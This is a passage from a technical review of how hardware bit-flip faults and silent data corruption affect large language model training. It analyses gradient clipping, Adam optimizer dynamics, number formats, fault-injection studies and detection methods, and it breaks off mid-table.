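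In the single-kernel tests, the gradient norm before clipping stayed at about 2 in most runs. In some runs with backward faults, it peaked between 10² and 10¹⁹, and it became infinite with faults in bit e₇ in kernels BP₁ and BP₅ and in bit e₆ in BP₄. No forward fault raised the norm in this way.

The largest finite errors probably came from corrupted saved activations. By the exponent formula, flipping e₆ can produce a huge number only if the original was at least 2. The gradients and weights of a small language model are almost always smaller, but activations are often 2 or larger. Backward matrix products read saved activations when computing weight gradients and when computing gradients inside attention, which need the saved queries, keys and values. Altenbernd and colleagues number the backward kernels without stating their roles, so the results don't show which of these two computations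 produced the errors.

Faults in BP₄ and BP₉ had the strongest effects. Flipping e₆ in BP₉ in one of every ten steps raised the evaluation loss from 4.30 to about 4.6, which corresponds to a perplexity about 35% higher. The paper gives a similar loss, 4.77, for the same bit and fault rate in "FP₉", which supports reading that label as a misprint for BP₉.

These tests corrupted bfloat16 arithmetic on tensor cores. That arithmetic still worked when Zheng and colleagues tested defective GPUs on matrix multiplication, so the fault-injection results don't show that real GPUs often produce such errors.

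Large gradient errors do occur on real hardware. Zheng and colleagues describe ten training runs that ByteDance started from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. Six had loss spikes, which came at different steps. A software bug would normally recur at the same step, so the engineers took the random, very large gradient values as a sign of faulty floating-point units and removed the affected machines.

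### What clipping does to a corrupted gradient

When the gradient norm ‖g‖ exceeds the limit τ, clipping multiplies every entry by τ/‖g‖. The weight gradient of W in the example has the entries 2, 1, −4 and −2 and a norm of 5. With τ = 1, clipping has four quite different results:

| Fault | Norm | Gradient after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | (0.4, 0.2, −0.8, −0.4) |
| e₅ flipped in the 2, giving 8.6 × 10⁹ | 8.6 × 10⁹ | (1, 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, −4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, −2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰) |
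| e₆ flipped in the 2, giving 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | Infinite | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| e₇ flipped in the 1, giving infinity | Infinite | (0, NaN, 0, 0) |

When a fault makes one gradient entry huge but finite, clipping keeps the step at a normal size, but nearly all of the step is along the corrupted entry, so the update direction is wrong.

In the third row, every entry is finite but the norm is infinite, because computing it requires squaring each entry, and 3.7 × 10¹⁹ squared exceeds the largest 32-bit float, 3.4 × 10³⁸. The scaling factor is then 1/∞ = 0, so clipping sets all the gradients to zero. Any entry above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ has this effect, which probably explains why the finite norms in Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments stopped at around 10¹⁹.

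When the gradient is zero, the optimizer still moves the weights using only momentum, its running average of past gradients, so the current batch contributes nothing to the direction. One such step usually does little harm. It might be more dangerous where the loss is very sensitive to the weights, because the old direction may no longer be a good one, but Altenbernd and colleagues leave this open.

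A fault does more damage when training on many GPUs, because one corrupted copy can waste the work of all the others. Averaging over 16 copies would reduce 3.7 × 10¹⁹ to 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which is small enough for the norm to be finite, but nearly the whole step would then go to one wrong entry, as in the second row.

An infinite norm forces finite gradient entries to zero, but an infinite entry becomes NaN, as in the last row, because zero times infinity is NaN. The NaN will corrupt a weight unless the software checks for it and skips the step. Altenbernd and colleagues' statement that an infinite norm forces all gradients to zero is therefore true only if every entry is finite.

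In their runs, clipping kept training from stalling but did not prevent all damage. With clipping on and e₆ flipped in BP₉, the loss repeatedly rose and came back down as training continued. Without clipping, training stalled because of how the optimizer handles very large gradients, which the next section explains.

Clipping has also failed to prevent divergence on a defective machine. Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, trained language models on 12 machines that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests, clipping the gradient norm at 1 in every run. At the normal learning rate, each machine's final loss was at most 0.17% above that of a healthy machine. At ten times that rate, training on one machine diverged. Pei et al. suggest that a corrupted outlier can still change the direction of the update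 after clipping, as in the second row of the table.

Pei and colleagues then tried limiting each gradient entry separately. One method used the same limit θ for every entry. The other divided the square of each entry g by V, the optimizer's running average of that entry's past squared values. If g²/V exceeded θ, the method reduced the entry's magnitude to √(θV).

Suppose an entry normally has a magnitude of 2⁻²⁰ and a flip in e₄ raises it to 0.0625. A fixed limit of 0.001 would still leave it at about 1,000 times its normal size. The relative limit with θ = 100 would reduce it to ten times its normal size, provided V does not yet include the corrupted value.

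The experimental results are consistent with this arithmetic. Fixed limits of 0.005 and 0.001 did not reliably prevent divergence. A limit of 0.0002 did, but it made training noticeably worse on the healthy machine. Relative limits prevented divergence with less harm to training, but in runs that continued from a healthy checkpoint, they only made loss spikes rarer and did not eliminate them.

Neither kind of limit prevented NaN. In a model with wider layers, one machine produced very large gradient spikes and a slowly rising loss before the first NaN appeared. When Pei and colleagues skipped every step that contained a NaN, training still diverged after 1,500 steps, evidently because large finite errors kept damaging the model between the skipped steps. These results come from defective hardware, so they are stronger evidence about clipping than results from injected faults, but we cannot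 tell from them whether each error began in the forward or the backward pass.

### How much the component matters

Xia and colleagues found large differences between components such as queries, keys and the MLP in the forward pass, but much smaller ones in the backward pass. When they corrupted the gradient of each component's output with the same settings as before, most components produced similarly large deviations in training.

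The linearity of the backward pass explains part of this result. Softmax can mask a forward error in a key, but nothing comparable limits a wrong gradient as it propagates backward. The choice of components probably matters as well, because all the targets in each model were in a single block and their errors flowed into nearly the same earlier layers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether a fault near the model's output does more harm than one near its input.

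The heavy corruption could also have hidden differences between components. If the roughly 25,000 flips in top exponent bits make the gradient norm infinite, clipping either discards the step or produces NaN, whichever component the fault was in. The extra tests with changed settings covered only the forward pass. Repeating the experiment with a few corrupted elements per fault, in several blocks, would show whether backward sensitivity is really uniform.

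These experiments also leave out direct faults in weight gradients, since the injector never changes a finished one.

### Why weight gradients tolerate faults better

Tyagi and colleagues found that corrupting finished weight gradients had little effect on final perplexity, while faults in forward outputs and input gradients often did serious damage. At matched fault rates, about 60% of runs with faults in forward outputs or input gradients crashed. The pattern was similar in FP16, bfloat16 and FP8. The training phase predicted the outcome better than whether the software skipped steps with a NaN loss.

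This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own remark that activation errors are discarded while weight-gradient errors persist in the model. A weight-gradient error affects the weights directly, but an input-gradient error also affects them, through the weight gradients of earlier layers, and it reaches many more weights.

Tyagi and colleagues attribute the resilience of weight gradients to momentum, which smooths a corrupted gradient over several steps, and to averaging across GPUs, which divides its error by the number of GPUs. Both effects are real, but neither explains the difference between the phases.

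Momentum, in the simple form m ← 0.9m + 0.1g, spreads an error in one gradient over later updates without reducing the total. An error δ changes the next updates in proportion to 0.1δ, 0.09δ, 0.081δ and so on, which add up to δ. Adam also divides by a second running average, which changes these amounts. Momentum acts on every weight gradient, including one that is wrong because of an earlier fault in an input gradient.

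The same problem affects the averaging argument. In the two-layer example, suppose one of 16 GPUs has the fault and all the others compute the correct gradient:

| Fault on one GPU | Affected entry on that GPU | Correct entry | Average over 16 GPUs | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight gradient of W | 32 | 2 | 3.875 | 30/16 |
| Input gradient of W | −80, in the weight gradient of V | −5 | −9.69 | −75/16 |

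Averaging divides both errors by 16. Tyagi and colleagues argue that input-gradient faults avoid this dilution because they occur before any communication between GPUs, but the weight gradients they corrupt still go through the same averaging. Their runs used sequence parallelism, which divides work on the same text among several GPUs. This could spread an activation or input-gradient error to other GPUs before averaging, weakening the dilution. Tyagi and colleagues didn't measure how much this contributed.

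A better explanation is how far the error spreads. Suppose a flip adds 1/16 to one number. If that number is in a weight gradient, the error has a norm of 1/16. If it is in an input gradient, the layer before multiplies the error by its own saved input to compute its weight gradient. If that input has 768 entries of about 1, as it might in the smaller GPT-2 after normalization, the error in that layer's weight gradient has a norm of √768/16, or about 1.7, which is 28 times as large. The error also reaches many earlier layers.

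Overflow probably widens the gap. A corrupted weight gradient of 2¹⁰⁸ goes almost directly to clipping, which computes an infinite norm and discards the step. A corrupted input gradient of the same size first passes through many more multiplications and sums. If any overflows, the result can be infinity or NaN, which clipping cannot remove. This would fit the high crash rate for input gradients, although the paper doesn't trace individual crashes to their cause.

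Varying the number of GPUs would test the averaging explanation. If averaging protects weight gradients, faults in them should become much more harmful when the same model trains on one GPU, and the gap between weight gradients and input gradients should shrink. If the gap instead comes from how far errors spread, it should remain.

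## Following a fault through the optimizer and over a whole training run

After clipping, the gradient goes to the optimizer, usually Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight w, Adam keeps two running averages: m, the average of past gradients (momentum), and v, the average of their squares. With current gradient g and learning rate η, one step is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm/(√v + ε)

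The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly past values fade from the averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Altenbernd and colleagues used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The full rule also corrects for the averages starting at zero, which matters mainly early in training. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

### One outlier gradient in Adam

Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time, in some unit, so that m = v = 1 and each step moves the weight by η. A flip in exponent bit e₄ then multiplies one gradient by 65,536:

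m = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 65,536 = 6,554.5

v = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 65,536² ≈ 4,294,968

Since √v is about 2,072, the update is 6,554.5η/2,072, or about 3.2η. A much larger outlier G would give the same result, because G cancels in 0.1G/√(0.001G²) = 0.1/√0.001 ≈ 3.2.

Momentum then prolongs the error. At each later step, m shrinks by 10% but √v by only 0.05%, so the weight keeps moving in the same direction by slightly smaller amounts. The total movement is about 32η, ten times the first update.

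Once the momentum has faded, the weight barely changes. Its gradient is back to 1, but √v is still close to 2,000, so each step moves the weight by about η/2,000. Because v shrinks by 0.1% per step, the weight takes about 14,200 steps to return to half its normal speed. Each tenfold increase in the outlier's size adds about 4,600 steps.

Clipping shortens this delay but doesn't remove it. In a model with 60 million weights and a gradient norm of 1, a typical gradient entry is about 0.00013. An outlier that clipping has reduced to 1 is still 7,700 times larger, and the affected weight needs about 9,900 steps to return to half its normal speed. One slow weight among millions is harmless, but a fault in an input gradient can slow many weights at once.

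Without clipping, g² can exceed the largest 32-bit number, which makes v infinite. Multiplying v by 0.999 leaves it infinite, so every later update is m/∞ = 0 and only weight decay still changes the weight. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned clipping off, a single corrupted gradient stalled training in this way. If g itself is infinite, m is infinite too, and ∞/∞ turns the weight into NaN.

### Faults in aggregation, optimizer state and weights

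The same flip has very different effects depending on which value it changes. The table is again for a start of g = m = v = 1 with no clipping. Each fault multiplies a value by 65,536, except in the row where it divides v by that number.

| Corrupted value | First update | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on one of 16 devices, before averaging | 3.2η | Half speed after about 8,600 steps |
| Gradient after averaging | 3.2η | Half speed after about 14,200 steps |
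| m | 59,000η | About 590,000η in total |
| v, multiplied | η/256 | Half speed after about 10,000 steps |
| v, divided | 31η | Updates more than twice the normal size for about 290 steps |
| Master weight | Normal | Wrong weight until training moves it back |

Averaging over 16 devices reduces the outlier to about 4,100 but leaves the first update at 3.2η, because Adam divides by the outlier's size. Averaging therefore protects weights from moderate errors much better than from enormous ones.

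An enlarged m causes by far the largest weight change of any fault in the table. At a learning rate of 0.001, the weight would move by 59 in a single step. When a gradient is too large, v also grows and limits the update, but a flip in m leaves v unchanged. Gradient clipping doesn't help either, because it acts on the gradient before the optimizer uses it.

A fault that shrinks v is more dangerous than one that enlarges it. A small v normally means that gradients have been tiny, so the optimizer takes large steps until v builds up again. Shrinking a gradient value, by contrast, usually does little harm.

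A wrong master weight leaves both of Adam's moving averages intact, but Adam corrects the weight slowly because each step is normally about the learning rate η or less. If a flip turns 0.01 into 2.56 and η is 0.001, moving the weight back takes roughly 2,500 steps, even if every gradient points in the right direction.

How many copies of the model a fault corrupts depends on how the system stores these values. If every device keeps its own weights and optimizer state, a fault in one device's master weight affects only that device's copy. Gradient averaging doesn't repair the fault, because every copy receives the same averaged gradient and the difference between them remains. Many large systems split the optimizer state across devices, so that each device updates its own share of the weights and sends the results to the others. A fault in optimizer state or in a master weight then reaches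 every copy. An error made while summing the gradients can also reach every copy, but if the averaged gradient is corrupted after it arrives at one device, only the weights that device updates are wrong.

A checkpoint stores the weights and usually m and v. An error while writing the checkpoint doesn't affect the current run, but restoring that file puts the error in every copy of the model. If the running model is already corrupted, each new checkpoint saves the corruption too. Restoring the latest one then brings the corruption back, and engineers may not know which earlier checkpoint is clean.

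### Which faults caused lasting harm

Experiments with simulated accelerators showed much of this pattern before the recent studies of language models. *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (He, 2023) reports a study of more than 2.9 million fault injections, which also appeared at the ISCA computer-architecture conference that year. Each injection imitated a bit flip lasting one clock cycle in an accelerator based on NVIDIA's open-source NVDLA design. The workloads were mainly image networks but included a Transformer for translation, and the runs used eight devices.

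In 82.3% to 90.3% of the experiments, depending on the workload, the fault did not significantly affect final accuracy. In most of these, accuracy was slightly higher than without a fault, perhaps because the disturbance acted as regularization. The remaining experiments produced NaN or infinity, or their accuracy fell.

In one kind of failure, which He calls SlowDegrade, accuracy declined for 10 to 100 steps, stayed low, and could take 10,000 to 100 million steps to recover. Adam's momentum explains the decline, and its enlarged v explains the long plateau. In all these runs, the optimizer's running averages contained values between 3.6 × 10⁹ and 1.1 × 10¹⁹ right after the fault. Such values were necessary but not sufficient for this failure, since training could recover when only a few averages were affected. Where they did disrupt training, doubling its length restored accuracy only in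 the Transformer workload.

The other route to lasting damage in He's study went through batch normalization, which keeps a running average of the variance of a layer's inputs. Modern language models normalize each token separately and keep no such average, so they don't have this route. Gradient clipping also blocks most of the Adam route. If clipping limits the gradient norm to 1, neither m nor v can exceed 1, so values of 10⁹ can arise only from a fault after clipping, for example in the optimizer state itself.

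He argues that the number of devices makes little difference because, although averaging reduces the error, a larger system trains for fewer steps and has less time to recover. The experiments didn't test this. By the arithmetic above, averaging over 10,000 devices wouldn't change the first update from an outlier of 10¹⁰ but would shorten the recovery by about 18,000 steps.

*Exploring and Mitigating Failure Behavior of Large Language Model Training Workloads* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a newer source of evidence on optimizer faults in language models. According to Tyagi and colleagues' comparison of earlier work, Yu, Gu and colleagues injected transient faults into the forward pass, gradients and optimizer state in more than 300,000 runs, which took over 5,000 hours, or about a minute per run. At the speed of Altenbernd and colleagues' smallest model, that is about 60 steps. Runs of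 that length can reveal crashes and quick recoveries, but not a weight that learns too slowly for the next 10,000 steps.

### How the rate and duration of faults affect the loss

Altenbernd and colleagues measured how damage grows with the rate of faults by repeatedly corrupting one sensitive backward kernel in their 60-million-parameter model. Clipping was on, and the fault-free loss was 4.30. The last column divides the increase in loss by the number of faulty steps:

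| Steps with a fault | Evaluation loss after 1,000 steps | Increase per faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 7.38 ± 0.073 | 0.003 |
| One in 10 | 4.77 ± 0.046 | 0.005 |
| One in 100 | 4.33 ± 0.018 | 0.003 |
| One in 1,000 | 4.30 ± 0.003 | Too small to measure |

The damage was roughly proportional to the number of faulty steps, with no sign of a rate below which faults did no damage. At one fault in 1,000 steps, an effect of the same size per fault would be too small to distinguish from the variation between random seeds.

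Bursts of consecutive faults gave similar results. A fault that began at step 500 and lasted one step left the final loss at 4.30, while one that lasted nine steps left it at 4.35, an increase of about 0.006 per faulty step. Consecutive faults may therefore do slightly more harm than scattered ones, since the optimizer has no clean steps between them, but the two tests also differed in when the faults occurred.

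After a burst, the weight updates immediately jumped in size, while the loss rose gradually and then settled slightly above its earlier level. Momentum would produce this delay, because it keeps moving the weights in the wrong direction after the fault ends.

Longer runs showed that the damage can last. Altenbernd and colleagues trained three models for 10,000 steps and injected a fault about once every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps:

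| Model size | Fault-free loss | Loss with faults |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 |

The models trained with faults ended with the loss that fault-free training had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average. The smaller loss increase in the largest model isn't good evidence that larger models tolerate faults better, because that model had only three runs and a different mix of flipped bits.

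If each fault set a production run back by the same amount, one fault a week would cause only a trivial loss of progress. But the experiment deliberately avoided the bits most likely to cause NaN, and a defective GPU can produce far more than one error a week. Faults that keep recurring or produce NaN are therefore the greater danger.

### Four ways a faulty run can develop

The LLM-PRISM experiments of Tyagi and colleagues followed such recurring faults through complete training runs. The paper describes four patterns:

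| Pattern | Loss curve | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Spike-and-recover | Brief spikes, then normal | Occasional NaN, which the software handles by skipping the step |
| Spike-and-degrade | Frequent spikes, then a steady rise | So many skipped steps that learning stops |
| Silent degradation | No NaN, but the loss stays above normal | Wrong but finite values keep changing the weights |
| Gradual drift | Looks normal | Small errors, mostly in the backward pass, accumulate in the weights |

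Spike-and-degrade results partly from a safeguard. Mixed-precision training multiplies the loss by a scaling factor so that small gradients don't round to zero. When NaN or infinity appears, the software skips the step and halves the factor. This works well for a rare overflow, but a defective GPU can trigger it repeatedly. Sixteen halvings reduce a factor of 65,536 to 1, after which small gradients may round to zero, so that the model learns little even from steps without faults.

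When faults occurred in 0.1% to 1% of steps, final perplexity was indistinguishable from that of fault-free runs in all three number formats. Damage became visible at rates of 5% and above. Weight drift appeared at a lower rate, about 1%, so the weights could drift while the loss curve looked normal.

Even a fault in every step often did no visible harm. In FP16, the median final perplexity at that rate was 28.58, against 28.54 without faults, but the worst 5% of runs ended above 192.4. Results varied partly because the faults hit different stages, and weight-gradient faults had little effect. The median therefore gives little idea of the risk from a particular defective GPU.

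On the two downstream tests, models from spike-and-degrade runs did poorly throughout. The smaller losses described earlier, in models with near-normal perplexity, came from spike-and-recover and gradual-drift runs.

### Why the ranking of number formats reverses

For the smaller GPT-2 model, Tyagi and colleagues report how many runs crashed and how many finished with a perplexity more than 1% from normal. The remaining runs were unchanged:

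| Format | Unchanged | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

The paper ranks FP8 as the most resilient format, followed by bfloat16 and then FP16, because final perplexity varied least in FP8. But this comparison leaves out crashes, the most common failure, because a crashed run has no final perplexity. Counting them reverses the order and puts FP16 first.

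Which ranking is better depends on whether a developer worries more about crashes or about runs that finish with a worse model. A crash is obvious, and engineers can replace the GPU and restart from a checkpoint, but the second kind of failure may waste weeks of computation before anyone notices. FP8 did best at avoiding the second, since almost every FP8 run either crashed or ended normally.

FP16 has a narrower dynamic range than bfloat16 because it has five exponent bits and bfloat16 has eight. Tyagi and colleagues report these bit counts but mistakenly attribute FP16's many degraded runs to a "wider dynamic range" that allows large errors to remain finite. The narrower range fits the results better. An error in FP16 becomes infinite if it exceeds 65,504, and the software can then skip the step, while smaller errors damage the model without destroying it. In bfloat16, an error can reach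 10³⁸ and then cause overflow in later operations.

Range alone doesn't explain the crashes in FP8, whose largest values are even smaller. One possible cause, which the experiments didn't test, is that FP8 training uses scaling factors based on the largest value in a tensor, so a single outlier could make the other values round to zero.

### Early and late faults

LLM-PRISM started its faults at step 2,571, 5,142 or 7,713, and the earliest start produced the widest range of final perplexities. Tyagi and colleagues suggest that a model is more sensitive before it reaches a stable region of the loss. However, a fault that starts earlier also has more time to act, so the experiment can't separate greater sensitivity from the effect of a longer-lasting fault. If the three starting points mark the quarters of the run, the earliest faults were active for three times as many steps as the latest.

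A late fault, by contrast, leaves little time to repair the damage. In He's experiments, most of the runs that lost a little accuracy had received their fault late in training. Extending those runs by 10% brought accuracy to within two percentage points of normal, and extending them by 17% brought it to within half a point. To compare timing fairly, an experiment would need to inject the same number of faults at each point and then allow the same number of clean steps.

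### Training on defective machines

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* shows how real defects affect training, using 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. The researchers paired each with a healthy machine and ran the same deterministic training on both.

They isolated errors at two levels. To measure errors within a layer, they replaced the defective machine's results with the correct ones after each attention or feed-forward (MLP) module, so that errors could not accumulate. To measure errors in gradients, they let each training step run normally, then copied the healthy machine's weights to the defective one.

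Twelve of the 15 machines produced errors in the first test. On the worst machine, an average of 2.9% of the numbers in forward attention outputs were wrong. On another, the only errors affected fewer than one number in 10¹⁴. Errors often came in bursts separated by long periods without any, unlike the independent draws in LLM-PRISM. Some wrong values differed from the correct ones by factors of more than a trillion, although even a small error can produce such a ratio when the correct value is close to zero.

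The effect on the whole gradient was much smaller. Even in the worst step on the worst machine, the norm of the gradient error was 5.1% of the norm of the correct gradient. By contrast, some injected faults in Altenbernd and colleagues' tests raised the gradient norm by many orders of magnitude.

When the researchers stopped correcting the weights, pretraining loss stayed nearly identical on all 15 machines, but the weights drifted away from the healthy machine's. The drift rate was similar on most machines, even though the frequency and size of errors varied greatly. The paper concludes that errors only push training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss then determines how quickly the paths separate. This matches the gradual drift in LLM-PRISM and is another reason not to treat the distance between weights as a measure of damage.

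Real defects can also cause severe harm during fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on six question-answering tasks. On most of the defective machines, accuracy was close to that of the healthy machine, and the models' answers differed no more than after a change of random seed. But on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension task, the loss spiked sharply on three machines. Two recovered and finished with about 90% accuracy, similar to the healthy machine. On the third, the spike came near the end of training and the final accuracy was zero.

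These results are less alarming than those from injected faults, but the experiments may overstate the harm in some ways and understate it in others. Each model trained entirely on one defective machine, so no healthy machines diluted the errors. But frequent synchronization made at least one machine fail less often, and the runs may have been too short for loss spikes to appear in pretraining.

A follow-up study at Amazon, the source of the results on clipping with 12 defective machines in the previous section, examined which training settings make errors more harmful. One of those settings was β₂. The first two result columns below use the arithmetic for a very large outlier, with β₁ = 0.9, and the last two show the measured results:

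| β₂ | First update | Total movement | Highest final loss, relative to a healthy machine | Machines more than 0.5% worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.45η | 5.8η | +0.17% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1.0η | 10η | +0.27% | 0 |
| 0.999 | 3.2η | 32η | +3.08% | 6 |

The study attributes the trend to instability, since a higher β₂ also caused more loss spikes on the healthy machine. By the arithmetic, a higher β₂ also lets each outlier move a weight further, which may be another reason for the trend. The results can't distinguish between the two explanations, but they show that faults may look more harmful at 0.999, the value Altenbernd and colleagues chose, than they would at 0.95.

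The follow-up also gives better evidence on timing than LLM-PRISM. At the high learning rate, training from scratch diverged on one machine and ended with a clearly higher loss on others. When the researchers started from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000, after the learning rate had finished rising, no machine's final loss was more than 0.05% worse. The faulty period was only a fifth shorter, so the shorter exposure alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But with a different learning rate and β₂ = 0.99, five machines ended with a loss more than 0.5% worse even when they started from a healthy checkpoint at step 3,000.

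Finally, the size of the model affected whether errors occurred. One machine made errors when the model's layers were 2,048 numbers wide but not when they were 1,024 wide. Another trained the standard model, which is 2,304 wide, without error but produced NaN at a width of 6,144. The researchers suggest that larger models use the hardware more intensively or activate faulty circuits that smaller ones leave idle. An injection experiment that keeps the error rate fixed as the model grows would miss this effect.

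## Comparing the stages and deciding what to protect

A developer who can afford to protect only part of training needs to know which stage is most vulnerable, and the three main injection studies give different answers. Altenbernd and colleagues found nearly all the measurable damage in the backward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found forward outputs about as vulnerable as input gradients, and weight gradients much less so. Xia and colleagues found large differences between components in the forward pass but not in the backward pass. Their experiments differ in almost every setting:

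| Setting | Altenbernd and colleagues | Tyagi and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Inputs to matrix-multiply instructions, in one kernel at a time | Finished forward outputs, input gradients and weight gradients | Outputs of Transformer components, and the gradients of those outputs |
| Corruption in a faulty step | One bit per instruction, on one SM and one lane | A pattern from simulated hardware, within one tile | Four bits in each of 100,000 elements |
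| Share of faulty steps | 10% | 0.1% to 100% | 1% |
| Devices | One | 16, one of them faulty | Several, one of them faulty (six in the protection tests) |
| Format | bfloat16 | FP16, bfloat16 and FP8 | bfloat16 in the protection tests |
| Faulty period | First 1,000 steps | From step 2,571 or later to the end | Up to 953 steps, starting around step 1,000 |
| Measure of harm | Evaluation loss | Crashes, and final perplexity more than 1% from normal | Largest and final change in training loss |

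### Which differences matter

Part of the conflict comes from the word "backward". The ten backward kernels that Altenbernd and colleagues tested include products that compute input gradients and others that compute weight gradients, and two of them, BP₄ and BP₉, had the strongest effects. This result agrees with that of Tyagi and colleagues if both kernels compute input gradients, but conflicts with it if either computes weight gradients. The second case is plausible because the largest errors probably came from products that read saved activations, as every weight-gradient product does. One profiling run could settle this by showing the shape of each kernel's output, since a weight-gradient product's output has the same shape as a weight matrix.

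If the disagreement is real, the first explanation to check is the amount of corruption. A fault confined to one tile damages a small patch of a weight gradient, whereas corrupting every instruction on one lane spreads errors over much more of it. The number of GPUs could also matter, since training on a single GPU involves no averaging across GPUs to dilute the errors.

The choice of measure probably explains most of the gap for forward faults. Flips in the top exponent bit usually produced NaN in forward kernels too. Altenbernd and colleagues based their ranking mainly on evaluation loss, which is undefined when a run produces NaN, while Tyagi and colleagues counted crashes. The same forward faults can therefore look harmless in the first study and disastrous in the second.

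The timing of the comparison may have hidden smaller effects. Altenbernd and colleagues raised the learning rate steadily over the first 1,000 steps, so their whole comparison of kernels took place during warm-up, when a wrong gradient moves the weights less than it would later. This applies to both passes and can't change which has the larger effect, but it could make the weaker effect smaller than the variation between seeds.

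A single experiment could distinguish between these explanations. It would start from one checkpoint and corrupt three sites in the same layer: the forward output, the input gradient and the weight gradient. At each site it would vary the number of corrupted elements (one, nine or 100,000), the flipped bit (the top exponent bit or e₄) and the number of GPUs (one or 16). Running each of the 36 combinations 100 times would take 3,600 runs, less than half as many as Tyagi and colleagues carried out. The margin of error for each combination would be at most ten percentage points, small enough to tell a 60% crash rate from a 5% one.

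If forward faults crashed runs when they hit the top exponent bit and otherwise didn't change the loss, differences in how harm was measured would explain the conflict. If weight-gradient faults became dangerous only when they covered many elements, the amount of corruption would explain it. If they became dangerous only when training ran on one GPU, the explanation would be that averaging gradients across GPUs dilutes the faults.

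### From harm per injection to risk

Even an agreed ranking would not show where to put protection, because faults do not land in every stage equally often. If N faults occur, the expected number that do damage is

N × Σₛ pₛhₛ

where pₛ is the share of faults that land in stage s and hₛ is the probability that such a fault does damage. Injection experiments estimate hₛ. For transient faults in matrix multiplication, pₛ is roughly the stage's share of the time spent on matrix products.

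The table applies this to the three matrix products of a linear layer, which are about equal in size. The harm rates are invented for illustration:

| Product | Share of faults | Invented harm rate | Damaging faults per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward output | 1/3 | 6% | 20.0 |
| Input gradient | 1/3 | 6% | 20.0 |
| Weight gradient | 1/3 | 1% | 3.3 |

A random fault does damage 6% of the time in the forward pass and 3.5% of the time in the backward pass. But the backward pass does twice as much computation, so it receives twice as many faults. Out of every 1,000 random faults, 43.3 do damage, and 23.3 of those (54%) occur in the backward pass.

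Activation checkpointing changes the answer again, because it saves memory by computing each forward product twice. The same training then involves a third more matrix multiplication and has 1,333 faults instead of 1,000. Suppose a fault in the recomputation does damage 2% of the time (also an invented figure), since it can spoil gradients but not the loss. Recomputation then adds 6.7 damaging faults, bringing the total to 50. Forward products, original and recomputed, now account for 26.7 of these, so just over half the risk is in the forward pass, whereas most of it was previously in the backward pass.

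The published studies weight the stages differently. LLM-PRISM samples the phases equally, which matches the table. Xia and colleagues injected 813 faults in each run of their protection tests, and about half of them (403) were forward faults.

Running time is a poor guide to pₛ for a defective GPU. A chip that fails only in normalization causes no faults in the three products above, so the shares have to come from records of real defects. Replacing hₛ with the average number of training steps lost also helps, because a crash and a slight loss of quality then count differently.

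### Checking for NaN and for unusual updates

The simplest protection is to skip a step when the loss is NaN or infinite, as described in the previous section. Tyagi and colleagues trained with and without this check. In FP16, with faults in at least 5% of steps, the check changed the most common bad outcome from crashing or diverging to a brief spike followed by recovery. It also reduced crashes in bfloat16.

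The check does not catch finite errors. Among runs that did not diverge, final perplexity was up to about 600% above normal in FP16 (around 200 instead of 28.5) and up to about 400% above in bfloat16. The check made such results rarer, but extreme cases remained.

A check on the loss also can't detect a NaN that first appears in a gradient until the next step, because the program computes the loss before the backward pass. By then the NaN may have entered the weights, and skipping later steps won't remove it. Checking the gradient norm before the update can catch it in time.

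Altenbernd and colleagues include that check in a detector that also looks for sudden changes in the size of Adam's updates. For each group of weights it computes the root mean square of the updates, and Rₜ is the largest of these values at step t. The detector raises an alarm when

|Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁| > μ/(α√ΔGₜ)

Here μ is the average change in R during warm-up, ΔGₜ is the rise in the gradient norm since the previous step (zero if the norm fell), and α sets the sensitivity. With their choice of α = 0.05, if the norm rises by 1, R must change by more than 20 times its usual amount to trigger an alarm. If the norm rises by 10,000, a change of more than a fifth of the usual amount is enough. After an alarm, the software recomputes the step.

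In the 10,000-step runs described earlier, recomputation restored the final loss to its fault-free value for all three model sizes. The detector raised no false alarms in fault-free training and added about 1% to the running time. In a separate test on the smallest model, Altenbernd and colleagues found that a higher α caught a larger share of the injected faults but caused more false alarms. They left out other standard scores for detectors, arguing that these are uninformative when many faults do no visible harm.

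The formula has a weakness that faults in the backward pass would not reveal. If the gradient norm falls or stays the same, ΔGₜ is zero and the threshold becomes infinite. A flip that enlarges Adam's momentum leaves the gradient unchanged, so the detector can miss the most damaging fault in the previous section's comparison. A later step may trigger the detector, but recomputing that step would not undo the earlier update.

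### A comparison on common faults

Xia and colleagues tested several methods on the same checkpoints, data and fault schedules, using Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B with randomly initialised weights. One of the methods, ATTNChecker, uses checksums to detect and correct extreme errors in attention. Another, LLMFT, is the learned detector that Yu, Gu and colleagues proposed. "Small" faults corrupt ten elements and "large" ones 100,000. The last four columns give the change in final training loss relative to a fault-free run:

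| Method | Added time, Llama / Qwen | Llama, small | Llama, large | Qwen, small | Qwen, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0172 | Diverged | 0.0230 | Diverged |
| NaN check | About 0 | 0.0172 | 0.118 | 0.0230 | 0.127 |
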